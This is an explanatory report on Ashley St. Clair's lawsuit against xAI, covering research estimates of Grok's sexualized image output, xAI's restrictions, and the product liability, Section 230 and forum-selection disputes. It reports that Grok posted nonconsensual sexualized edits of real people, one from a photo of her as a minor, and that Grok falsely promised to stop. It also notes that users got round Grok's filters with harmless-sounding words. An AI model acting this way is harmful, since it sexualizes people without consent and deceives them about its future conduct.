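# Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit against xAI over sexualized images made by Grok

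## What Grok's image editing did and what St. Clair alleges

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator with about a million followers on the social network X, sued the AI company xAI in New York state court on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok, the company's chatbot, turned photographs of her into sexualized images at the request of X users and posted them publicly on X. Her lawyers at C.A. Goldberg, a firm that specializes in suing technology companies, report that the case moved to federal court almost immediately. Law360's docket page, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026), lists it as No. 1:26-cv-00386, before Judge Andrew L. Carter Jr. in Manhattan. xAI sued her in Texas the same day, arguing that X's terms of service require her to bring disputes there. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July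 2026 the New York judge declined to pause the transfer of her suit to a Texas federal court.

St. Clair's complaint has nine causes of action, including negligence and design defect (the claim that a product was unreasonably dangerous as designed), according to The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI*, which quotes the filing at length. She seeks compensatory and punitive damages and a court order against the company. Most of what the public knows about her case comes from that filing. Grok's edits of other people's photographs in the same weeks are much better documented, both by outside researchers and in xAI's own submissions to a regulator.

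### How the editing worked

xAI, which Elon Musk controls, makes Grok and owns X. On paper these are two businesses. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law, describes the developer of Grok and the operator of X as sister subsidiaries of X.AI Holdings Corp. since March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the direct parent of that holding company on 2 February 2026.

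People can use Grok through a chat window inside X, through a separate website and app, or by tagging @Grok, an account on X that xAI runs. In the first two cases, nobody else sees the picture unless the user shares a link to it. The company told the Commissioner that the @Grok account is in many ways "like any other user account on X," and what it produces in a public thread is public by default.

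When someone posted a photograph, another user could reply, tag @Grok and describe a change in ordinary words. Grok's image model altered the photograph, and the account posted the new version in the same thread, where the person pictured and their followers could see it. No one asked that person for consent, and the companies acknowledged to the Commissioner that they had no process for obtaining it from people whose images Grok altered. xAI's privacy assessment of Grok did not examine the @Grok account separately because the company regarded it as just another way to access its existing services, although the account added an audience for the altered images.

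People usually tagged Grok in replies to someone else's post. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those, the person tagging Grok had not written the post they were replying to. These figures cover every kind of request, including plain questions; at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images.

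Grok began generating images in August 2024, only within X and using another company's model. xAI replaced that model with its own, Aurora, in December 2024. The @Grok account began making images from text in March 2025 and editing existing images about a month later, so users had been able to edit pictures by tagging the account for about eight months when the scandal broke. In July 2025 xAI switched to a model called Grok Imagine, which kept faces more recognizable in edited pictures. On 23 and 24 December 2025, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including other people's. The button sent users to Grok's own website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it to X.

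An AFP report carried by LexisNexis attributes the flood of images to this new editing feature, but the numbers fit that account only loosely. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's X account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, a fourteenfold jump. The button had already been live for most of the quieter period. They attribute the change to Musk sharing a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, after which users joined in. The button may well have helped to spread the habit, but users got the public replies by tagging @Grok.

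### How many images

Most news reports repeat the figure of three million sexualized images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, which drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center, with the help of an AI classifier, labelled 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualized. It then applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images to get the three million figure. With a sample that large, sampling error in the 65 percent is under one percentage point. The estimate for sexualized images of children is less precise because it is scaled up from only 101 images in the sample. It is about 23,000, and sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

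The definition matters more than the sampling. The Center counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A beach photograph could qualify. The Center also did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, and did not try to determine consent, a caveat that Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* passes on and many headlines drop. Some of the three million will be pictures that people requested of themselves, or of nobody real. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualized images, and the number of nonconsensual ones among them is unknown. (Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.)

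Conger and her colleagues used a different method and got a lower number. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexual images of women.

Bouchaud's sample is earlier and does not claim to be exhaustive. It covers 20,000 images made for about 8,500 users from 25 December to 1 January. A Google model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 images supported its percentages. The two figures people quote from this work are that 53 percent of all the images showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and that 81 percent of those images showed women. Together, they mean that about 43 percent of the images in the sample showed a woman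 in minimal attire. (Elsewhere Bouchaud gives the share in minimal attire as 55 percent of the images with people in them. People appeared in 94 percent of the images, so this works out at just under 52 percent of the total, rather than 53.)

That is close to the Times's 41 percent, which came from a different week, different software and a somewhat different test. The agreement is the best reason to believe that sexualized pictures of women made up about two fifths of the account's output at the turn of the year, whether or not the three million figure is right. Bouchaud also found that public figures appeared in only 6 percent of the images. Most of the rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers.

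### The January restrictions

X's operator told the Canadian commissioner that it started its crisis protocol on 28 December, the day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two young girls. On 8 January xAI stopped users without a paid X subscription from generating images through @Grok. It says it also blocked the account that day from answering prompts that would produce sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. On 14 January X announced that no user, paying or not, could use Grok's account to edit images of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis." xAI told the commissioner that it extended its blocks to the chat window and the separate app the same day.

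AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's work, found that by 13 and 14 January the share of @Grok images showing people in minimal attire had dropped below 10 percent. Most of that drop must have come from the 8 January measures, since the second announcement, on 14 January, had barely taken effect. But the earlier measures cannot have blocked everything, or there would have been little left to forbid on 14 January.

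*Defective by Design?*, a law review commentary by Baldocchi, says the Associated Press found that a free X account in California could still produce nonconsensual images of other people after xAI had announced its limits. It also cites similar reports in The Verge on 14 January and WIRED on 15 January. A week later, the Times found that @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still dress women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate website and app still made sexual content in private. AI Forensics, working with WIRED, got far more explicit pictures there than on X, including full nudity. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that the same protections covered the app from 14 January, unless the protections were weak or covered less than the statement suggests.

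In March 2026 X's operator told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner replied that the original total was unknown, so the number remaining was unknown too. Months after the January pledge, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a Grok Imagine video on X that showed St. Clair, digitally altered to dance in a bikini.

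### What St. Clair alleges

St. Clair says she discovered the first image on 4 January, The Daily Beast reported. She alleges that a verified user found a photograph of her with two friends and asked Grok to put all three women in bikinis, and that Grok posted the result. xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round its safeguards with innocuous-sounding words, but the request quoted in the complaint explicitly asked for bikinis. X ordinarily sells its verification mark as part of a paid subscription, so the paywall of 8 January would probably not have stopped this user.

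St. Clair publicly replied to Grok that she did not consent to having her image altered. According to Business Standard's (2026) account of the filing, Grok described the picture as a joke and promised not to alter her photographs again without her explicit consent. "This was a lie," the complaint alleges. A chatbot can generate such a promise without any change to its software, and by xAI's own chronology, the company did not block requests for such edits to @Grok until four days after she found the first picture.

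More images followed. The complaint calls them "countless", while People Daily's *Elon Musk’s baby mama sues over explicit images generated by Grok* (2026) reports a claim of dozens. According to the filing, users found a photograph of St. Clair at 14, fully clothed, and had Grok put her in a bikini. News reports describe this allegation differently. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarizes the suit as alleging that Grok altered photographs, some of them from her childhood, to show her naked and in other sexual contexts. The passages of the complaint that The Independent and Baldocchi quote are narrower, describing a string bikini in the childhood image and sexually explicit poses in images of her as an adult. St. Clair, who is Jewish, also alleges that another image put her in a bikini covered with swastikas. At least one further image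 came from a request that used one of the words xAI later listed for the Commissioner as a way round its filters, so the company's explanation may hold for some of the images even though it fails for the first.

St. Clair alleges that she also reported various images to X, received an email saying it had found no violation, and saw much of the material stay up on Grok's account for more than seven days. xAI told the Commissioner that its acceptable use policy prohibited depicting people "in a pornographic manner." A moderator could have read that as not covering bikini edits, but this is a guess, since X has not explained the email.

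St. Clair says X then retaliated against her, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. By her account, X put warnings for nudity and hateful symbols on her replies to Grok and reduced her account's reach while the images stayed online. She says it also removed her verification mark and the year-long Premium subscription she had paid for in August, and cut off her earnings from the account. In a statement attached to the lawsuit, which Newsday quotes, she wrote, "I am humiliated and feel like this nightmare will never stop."

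The general pattern St. Clair describes has a great deal of support from outside her complaint. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of the images, and the companies did not deny to the Canadian commissioner that nonconsensual intimate images were on their services. Her complaint about slow removal also fits the evidence, because 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. So far, only her own account supports her claims about the email, the reduced reach and especially the motive for cutting off her income, and retaliation is an inference from the order of events. xAI did not comment on the suit when CNN asked, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The companies argued to the commissioner that responsibility lies with the user who types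 the request, because that user makes the picture.

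## The legal claims and whether Section 230 blocks them

Most of St. Clair's nine causes of action are ones a lawyer might plead over a defective physical product. The National Law Review lists them in an article that describes her suit without naming her: design defect, manufacturing defect, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive business practices, unjust enrichment, public nuisance, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of statutory privacy rights. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) names her and gives five of the same nine. She is suing only Grok's maker, not the users who typed the requests. The count of nine comes from the original filing. Her lawyers published an amended complaint on 23 January 2026, so she may have added or dropped claims since.

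St. Clair asked for damages and a restraining order to stop xAI from making more deepfakes of her, according to Feiner in *Grok undressed the mother of one of Elon Musk's kids*.

### Design defect

For this claim, Baldocchi applies the test from *Hoover v. New Holland*, a 2014 decision of New York's highest court. A plaintiff must show that the maker sold a product whose design was not reasonably safe, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. St. Clair does not have to prove that xAI meant to harm her. The court defined a defective product as one that is in a condition the consumer would not reasonably expect, is unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and is not useful enough to outweigh the danger of selling it.

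In *Hoover*, a teenager lost an arm when the spinning shaft of a tractor-powered post-hole digger caught her coat. The digger's owner had removed its plastic safety shield after it wore out, and the manufacturer blamed the accident on the removal. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a jury could find that a shield that failed in ordinary use was badly designed. xAI similarly blames "adversarial users." St. Clair can cite *Hoover* in response if Grok's safeguards failed when someone rephrased a request or, as she alleges about the first image, when someone asked outright.

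New York juries weigh several factors to decide whether a design was reasonably safe: how useful the product is, how likely it is to hurt someone, whether the maker could have built a safer version that still worked at a reasonable price, and whether the victim could have protected herself. St. Clair was not operating Grok, and the only precaution she could have taken was to remove her photographs from the internet.

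xAI itself has supplied much of the evidence that a safer version was possible. Its January restrictions quickly cut the share of revealing images from the @Grok account. Federal evidence rules bar a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove that the original was defective. They do allow it as proof that the fix was feasible, if the defendant disputes that.

xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota also helps St. Clair, because a company that can change Grok for one state will struggle to argue that a safer Grok was technically out of reach in December 2025. Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI told a federal court in July 2026 that it had "no practical choice but to restrict Grok Imagine's image-editing features" (quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI*, 2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied in its *Memorandum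 of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any financial loss looked minor because xAI could adjust its tool. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by the time the judge refused to suspend the law on 4 September.

Even a feasible change to Grok could make it less useful. xAI objects that the Minnesota law is too broad, and Techdirt, which is critical of Musk, agrees that it could cover people who edit photographs of themselves. xAI could make a similar argument to a jury, that filters strict enough to stop every abusive edit would also block many harmless ones. The strength of that argument depends on the alternative St. Clair proposes. Letting users edit only their own pictures would greatly limit the tool, since most people tagged Grok under other people's posts.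 A rule against undressing identifiable people would limit it far less, and it is hard to think of a use for that ability in a public thread that would outweigh the injury.

Her harder problem is whether Grok is a product. Product liability developed around physical goods, and American courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. Courts are still deciding which AI applications are products and which are services, according to *AI Product Liability* (2026), a survey by the law firm K&L Gates. Plaintiffs therefore name design choices as the defect, to avoid arguing over whether a particular output is protected expression. In May 2025, a federal judge let design defect and failure-to-warn claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over a chatbot. But Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' commentary, describes the "product" question as still open.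 St. Clair can point to similar design choices, such as the public posting of images and the lack of a consent check. But her injury comes from the images themselves, which makes the design harder to separate from the expression. Product cases also usually concern bodily harm or damaged property, and she is suing mainly over distress and humiliation.

If a Texas court hears the case, it may apply Texas law, which by statute requires proof of a safer alternative design. That requirement may hurt St. Clair less than it would most plaintiffs, given what xAI has said in Minnesota.

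The other two product claims look weaker. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a bad weld, and Grok seems to have worked as designed. To win on failure to warn, St. Clair must show that a warning would have prevented the injury, but the users who typed these requests knew what they were asking for.

### Negligence, emotional distress and the state statutes

To win on negligence, St. Clair must prove that xAI owed her a duty of care, breached it, and injured her as a result. Her strongest argument is that xAI had notice, because she says she had already complained about the images. She also alleges that the company could have foreseen that people would use the feature for harassment, according to NBC News' *Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children*. Duty is harder to prove, because New York courts are reluctant to hold a company responsible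 for what strangers do with its product. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the state's highest court ruled that handgun makers owed no duty to victims of shootings with illegally obtained guns. But a gunmaker loses control of a gun once it sells it, whereas xAI runs Grok as a continuing service and could have refused each request.

Intentional infliction of emotional distress is the hardest claim to prove. St. Clair must show extreme and outrageous conduct, severe distress caused by it, and either an intent to cause that distress or disregard of a substantial probability of causing it. Her complaint calls the conduct "utterly intolerable in a civilized society," which is standard legal language. New York's highest court remarked in 1993 that every such claim it had considered had failed because the conduct was not outrageous enough. A jury might well find it outrageous to let a chatbot keep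 making these pictures after the victim objected, but she must also show what people at xAI knew or intended. Proving the alleged retaliation would help her a great deal in showing this.

St. Clair's privacy claim could rest on either of two New York statutes. The first, more than a century old, forbids using a person's picture for advertising or trade without written consent, so she would have to connect the images to xAI's commercial interests. The second, from 2020, lets people sue over digitally made, sexually explicit depictions of themselves. It covers nudity and sexual conduct, so a bikini edit would probably not qualify, but some of the more explicit images she alleges might.

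The deceptive practices claim appears to rest on xAI's public statements about safety. Storyboard18 reports that xAI said the platform had strong protections against abusive content, while St. Clair says it had no effective guardrails. She would need to show that such statements materially misled consumers and that she was harmed as a result. That harm would be hard to show because the pictures would have hurt her whether or not anyone believed the statements. St. Clair also claims unjust enrichment, which New York courts tend to dismiss when it only repeats a plaintiff's other claims.

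### Why she pleads public nuisance

St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* that "xAI is not a reasonably safe product and is a public nuisance." Public nuisance is an old claim, best known from cases about blocked roads and polluted water. In New York, the plaintiff must show a substantial interference with a right common to the public, such as by endangering the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. A private plaintiff must also have suffered an injury different in kind from everyone else's.

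A public nuisance claim is attractive because a court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it, which here could mean changing what Grok does for everyone. The restraining order that St. Clair requested would protect only her. Damages would compensate her for past harm, but a company this large can treat them as a cost of business. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office notes that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for potential losses from Grok lawsuits and other claims.

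St. Clair can point to the number of images to argue that the harm is public, but the right not to be digitally undressed arguably belongs to each person separately, and many private injuries do not automatically amount to a violation of a public right. New York courts have also been cautious. In 2003 a state appeals court upheld the dismissal of the attorney general's nuisance suit against gunmakers. The more people Grok harmed in the same way, the harder it becomes for St. Clair to show that her own injury was different in kind. Her most distinctive facts are the edited photograph of her at 14 and the alleged retaliation.

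xAI can also say that its January restrictions ended any nuisance, although the evidence that they worked is patchy. An order about what an image generator may produce would probably draw the free speech objection that xAI raised in Minnesota.

### Section 230

These claims can succeed only if Section 230 doesn't block them. The 1996 statute forbids courts to treat the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider." It therefore protects xAI only if xAI provides such a service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. The main dispute is over where the information came from. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the same picture can have two content providers.

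St. Clair answers, in a passage of the complaint that Feiner quotes, that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." Her argument is strong. The user types a few words, Grok's model makes the new picture, including the parts of the body that the photograph did not show, and an account run by xAI posts it. Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful. In these cases the harm came from altering an innocent photograph. A federal appeals court said in 2008, in a case against the housing site Roommates.com, that an editor who deletes the word "not" from a user's statement that somebody did not steal something has helped to create the libel, and Grok changes much more than one word.

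The opposing argument is that the user does everything that matters, by picking the victim, supplying or pointing to the photograph, and specifying the change. Musk said on 14 January 2026 that Grok generates images only in response to user requests, and the companies made the same argument to the Canadian commissioner. In July xAI acted on this argument by suing a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was then defending itself against suits based on the opposite argument.

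In legal terms, xAI would call Grok a neutral tool. Courts have let services transform what others submit without becoming its author. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected Google and other search companies whose software had turned the location details of scam locksmiths into pins on a map. On this view, Grok is an elaborate photo-editing program. Grok also did what the user asked, whereas the editor in the Roommates.com example changed what the user meant.

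St. Clair has the better argument on the wording of the statute. Even if Musk's statement is entirely true, it shows only that the user is partly responsible, and Section 230 does not protect xAI if xAI is partly responsible too. The map comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a pin conveys roughly the location the locksmith supplied, while a user who asks for a bikini picture has not supplied the picture. xAI's best hope is a judge who regards the user's instruction as the content and Grok's drawing as mechanical. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated text, but his remark is not binding.

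If a court decided that users provided the images, St. Clair could still argue that her design claims concern how xAI built Grok and so do not treat it as a publisher. Goldberg has both lost and won with this argument. She represented Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend used fake Grindr profiles to send strangers to his home, and the federal appeals court in New York rejected his claims in 2019. Three years later, a judge in Oregon allowed Goldberg's design claims against Omegle, a video chat site that had paired an 11-year-old girl with an adult abuser, to go ahead. St. Clair's facts are better than Herrick's on one important point, because Grok made the images of her, while Herrick's former boyfriend wrote the fake profiles himself.

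Section 230 is most likely to block her complaints about how X treated her account. Restricting a user's reach or labelling her replies is the sort of decision publishers make, and her posts were clearly information she provided herself.

### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of St. Clair's claims or on whether Section 230 bars them. The July 2026 order reported by Mealey's mentions her likelihood of success on the merits, but this refers to her petition asking an appeals court to stop the transfer to Texas. The denial of early injunctive relief did not decide her claims. In August the parties were still disputing the Texas suit, which xAI asked the court to let proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. A ruling in the California class action over Grok also concerned where and when to hear the case.

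Other generative AI cases offer hints. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to get the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by its AI dismissed. A claim about AI output can therefore survive an attempt at dismissal, but this is not a holding on Section 230. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies sought dismissal under the First Amendment and did not invoke Section 230.

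xAI seems to have made a similar choice in Minnesota. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories for its challenge there, although a company confident that users provide Grok's images would have had an obvious reason to raise Section 230 as well. This is not a concession, and xAI may have had tactical reasons. But the two defences can pull against each other: the more xAI describes the images as its own protected speech, the harder it is to attribute them to somebody else. It could avoid the conflict by relying on its users' speech rights. Oddly, Minnesota's lawyers have helped it here by arguing that any First Amendment interest belongs to the users.

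David Himelfarb, a Toronto lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal, thinks the old defence that a company only hosts content and doesn't generate it "is falling apart." That is a reasonable prediction about Grok, but it hasn't been confirmed.

### How the other private suits differ

Three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in California in March 2026 over sexual images of them as minors. Plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined in July, Michigan Public (2026) reports. The claims include product liability, negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to the newsletter Law4Startups, which says the plaintiffs also argue that xAI profited by marketing unrestricted image generation and licensing its technology for use in other companies' tools. In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs also accuse xAI of obstructing a police investigation and add Stability AI, another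 maker of image models, as a defendant, according to their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser.

These plaintiffs should find it easier than St. Clair to show that risk outweighs utility, because sexual abuse images of real children are illegal and have no legitimate use. But St. Clair has the advantage that Grok's own account posted the images of her. The two newest plaintiffs say someone made the images of them through the Grok app, so they cannot rely on a public post by xAI as she can.

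Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI at the High Court in London in June 2026 over fake bikini images. Her claim rests on misuse of private information and data protection law, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). She does not have to prove that Grok is a defective product, and Section 230 does not apply in an English court. xAI may argue that an invented picture reveals nothing private. Data protection law may suit her better, since it also covers inaccurate information about a person. Asato nevertheless compares Grok to a car with a manufacturing fault, saying that a recall does not undo the harm already done. She wants a precedent that companies can be liable for the design of their AI systems.

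The suit most similar to St. Clair's is one that Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, filed in California on 18 November 2026. She alleges that when users posted requests under her photograph, Grok replied with sexualized versions of it, some with her hijab removed. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) lists seven causes of action, including design defect, failure to warn, three kinds of negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Her complaint makes the Section 230 argument more sharply than St. Clair's does: "A user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself."

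Al-Khatahtbeh does not plead public nuisance. Her lead claim is under a California statute on digitally made sexual images, and she seeks between $1,500 and $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the defendants acted with malice. Pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie may not be explicit enough for that statute. She also seeks an injunction requiring the defendants to filter Grok's prompts and outputs, refuse requests to undress identifiable people, and remove reported images within 72 hours. These requirements would change Grok much as a nuisance order might.

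Al-Khatahtbeh also sues X Corp., which operates the social network. This raises a separate Section 230 problem, because X Corp. could argue that the images came from "another" provider, its sister company xAI. She responds that X Corp. built Grok into the site as its own feature. She also says she never had a Grok account and never accepted xAI's terms of service, the contract xAI is using to move St. Clair's case to Texas.

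## xAI's countersuit and the fight over which court decides

So far, the courts' rulings in St. Clair's dispute with xAI have mostly been about where to hear it. xAI removed her suit from state to federal court on 15 January 2026, the day she filed it. A defendant can remove a state case if a federal court could have heard it from the start, usually because the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Removal also made a transfer to Texas possible, because a federal judge can send a case to another federal district, while a New York state judge can dismiss a case that belongs elsewhere but cannot send it to a court in another state.

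xAI also sued St. Clair that day in the Northern District of Texas. Reporters call this a countersuit, but a true counterclaim would have been part of her case, in front of her judge. xAI instead started a second case before Judge Reed O'Connor, which Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* lists as a contract dispute. The company's theory is that St. Clair broke X's terms of service by suing in New York. According to Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, the company sued after it learned of her action. The order matters a little, because federal courts usually let the first of two overlapping suits go ahead, although a valid forum selection clause can override that preference.

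### From New York to Texas

St. Clair asked the New York court for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that usually lasts days or weeks, and a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case. Judge Carter denied both requests but told xAI to explain why he should not grant an injunction after all, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). He also asked why the case should not go to Texas. Plaintiffs often lose emergency requests because they must show they are likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair. xAI could also point to the restrictions X had announced the day before she sued.

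In April St. Clair asked the Texas court to dismiss xAI's suit. She called it "jurisdictional bullying" and accused the company of trying to weaponize the forum selection clause to preempt her case, as Curley (2026) reports in *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*. She has a point, because xAI could ask Carter to transfer her case to Texas without filing a second lawsuit.

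Carter ordered the transfer on 23 June, according to the trade site PPC Land. A transfer does not end a case, so the losing side cannot appeal it right away. St. Clair instead asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, for a writ of mandamus, which is an order correcting a lower court. Appeals courts rarely grant these, and only when the judge's error is clear. She also asked Carter to hold the transfer until the appeals court answered. Mealey's reported on 8 July that he refused because she had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed. No report of a Second Circuit decision has surfaced. Without a pause, the transfer could go ahead, so both suits should now be in the same Texas district.

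In August xAI urged the Texas court to let its own suit continue, arguing that St. Clair had violated the terms by suing in New York federal court, according to Law360. In fact, she filed in state court, and xAI moved the case to federal court. Carter had already ordered the transfer by then, so xAI had little left to gain from its suit except money, most obviously the cost of defending itself in New York. American courts normally make each side pay its own lawyers, but some judges let a company recover legal fees as damages when the other side breaks a promise about where to sue. In July 2025 a federal judge in California took that view against X itself, after the watchdog group Media Matters accused X of breaking its own terms by suing Media Matters abroad.

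The Texas court issued a decision in xAI's suit on 20 October 2026. In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, lists it among recent rulings on whether users agreed to X's terms. The general press seems not to have reported the outcome, and it is unclear whether xAI's claim survived.

### Whether there was a contract

A forum selection clause binds people only if they agreed to the contract that contains it, which requires notice of the terms and some act of assent. Courts routinely enforce terms when a site makes users tick a box or click "I agree." They are more reluctant when a site merely posts its terms and treats any use as consent, and usually ask whether the user knew of the terms or could hardly have missed them. X and Grok both use something in between, a sign-in wrap, where a notice on the sign-up page tells users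 that they accept the linked terms by continuing. The law firm Proskauer, in *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), describes these cases as highly specific because they depend on whether the page makes clear that a particular click will bind the user.

Courts have good reason to require notice of a contract's terms. An early version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) treated any use of its services as agreement. Read literally, those terms would have bound a woman who wrote to Grok to object to a picture of herself.

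X began directing disputes to the Northern District of Texas in November 2024, so it must also show that people who joined earlier accepted the change. It announced the new terms in a pop-up with a button labelled "Got it." On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan held that the pop-up gave a user named Chen reasonable notice, and sent his suit over a closed account to Texas. Goldman doubts that clicking "Got it" amounts to accepting an offer, and thinks that a competent lawyer might have got a different result than Chen, who represented himself.

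St. Clair apparently gave up the argument that the notice of X's terms was too small by conceding that she had seen the terms. PPC Land reports that a California judge noted this concession when later reviewing the New York ruling. The argument would probably have failed anyway, because New York's federal courts have often accepted sign-up pages like X's.

### Whether the clause covers images other people requested

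Her better argument, which she made to Nolan, is that X's terms do not apply because her lawsuit has nothing to do with how she used X. It concerns pictures of her that Grok made and that she never agreed to. A contract about using a website should not govern every injury its owner might do to a customer. For example, nobody would expect the terms of service to decide which court heard her case if an X delivery van hit her.

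New York's federal appeals court accepted this kind of argument in *Phillips v. Audio Active* (2007). A musician had signed a recording contract that sent disputes "arising out of" it to England. The court let him keep his copyright claims in New York because they came from his rights as an author, not from the contract. But it also made clear that a clause covering disputes that "relate to" a contract would be broader. X's clause is broader in this way, since it covers disputes related to the terms or to X's services. Grok's account posted the images on X, and St. Clair said that users were working from pictures on her X profile, so it is hard to argue that the dispute is unrelated to X's services.

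Some of her allegations also concern her own use of X. The alleged retaliation, for example, depends on her having an account. Dropping that allegation would make her scope argument cleaner but would remove evidence that helps her elsewhere.

Still, the result is odd, because a woman who had never joined X could bring nearly the same claims over the same kind of image and choose her own court. St. Clair loses that choice because she has an account, although the account had no part in what the users asked Grok to do. Al-Khatahtbeh may face the same difficulty, since the companies will probably rely on X's terms even if she never accepted xAI's.

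St. Clair could also object that her contract is with X's operator, while she is suing Grok's maker. Courts often let a closely related company use a forum selection clause, and these two are sister companies. X added specific examples of the corporate affiliates its dispute provisions cover in a revision that took effect on 9 October 2026 (*Updates to our Terms of Service*, 2026). The examples may only spell out what the terms already meant, but they suggest that X's lawyers thought the provisions were worth clarifying.

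Carter must have rejected these arguments, or at least found them too weak, because under *Phillips* a judge who enforces a forum selection clause has to find that it covers the claims and the parties.

### How much weight the clause carries

A plaintiff has very little room to contest a forum-selection clause that is valid and covers the dispute. A federal judge considering a transfer ordinarily weighs the convenience of the parties and witnesses, and gives some weight to the plaintiff's choice of court. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the Supreme Court held that judges should consider neither when the parties have agreed on a court. Judges may then weigh only public interests, such as court congestion, which the Supreme Court expected would rarely outweigh the clause. A federal court in the Southern District of West Virginia explains that under an older case, *M/S Bremen v. Zapata*, courts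 enforce a clause unless doing so would be unreasonable.

*Atlantic Marine* also affects which state's law applies. A transferred case normally keeps the law it would have had in the first court, but a plaintiff who violates a valid forum-selection clause by suing elsewhere loses that benefit. Because of this rule and the choice of Texas law in X's terms, St. Clair may have to prove a safer alternative design under the Texas statute.

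xAI can cite a long run of decisions in which judges enforced X's Texas clause:

- In October 2025 a California judge sent an antitrust suit by Eliza Labs, which makes AI agents, to Texas. The plaintiffs had failed to show the "grave inconvenience" needed to override the clause, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025).
- In November 2025 a court in Connecticut did the same to a father who said Twitter had failed to remove a post about his young daughter. Goldman (2025), in *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld*, found the result unsurprising, although X had to prove what its page looked like with a screenshot from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.
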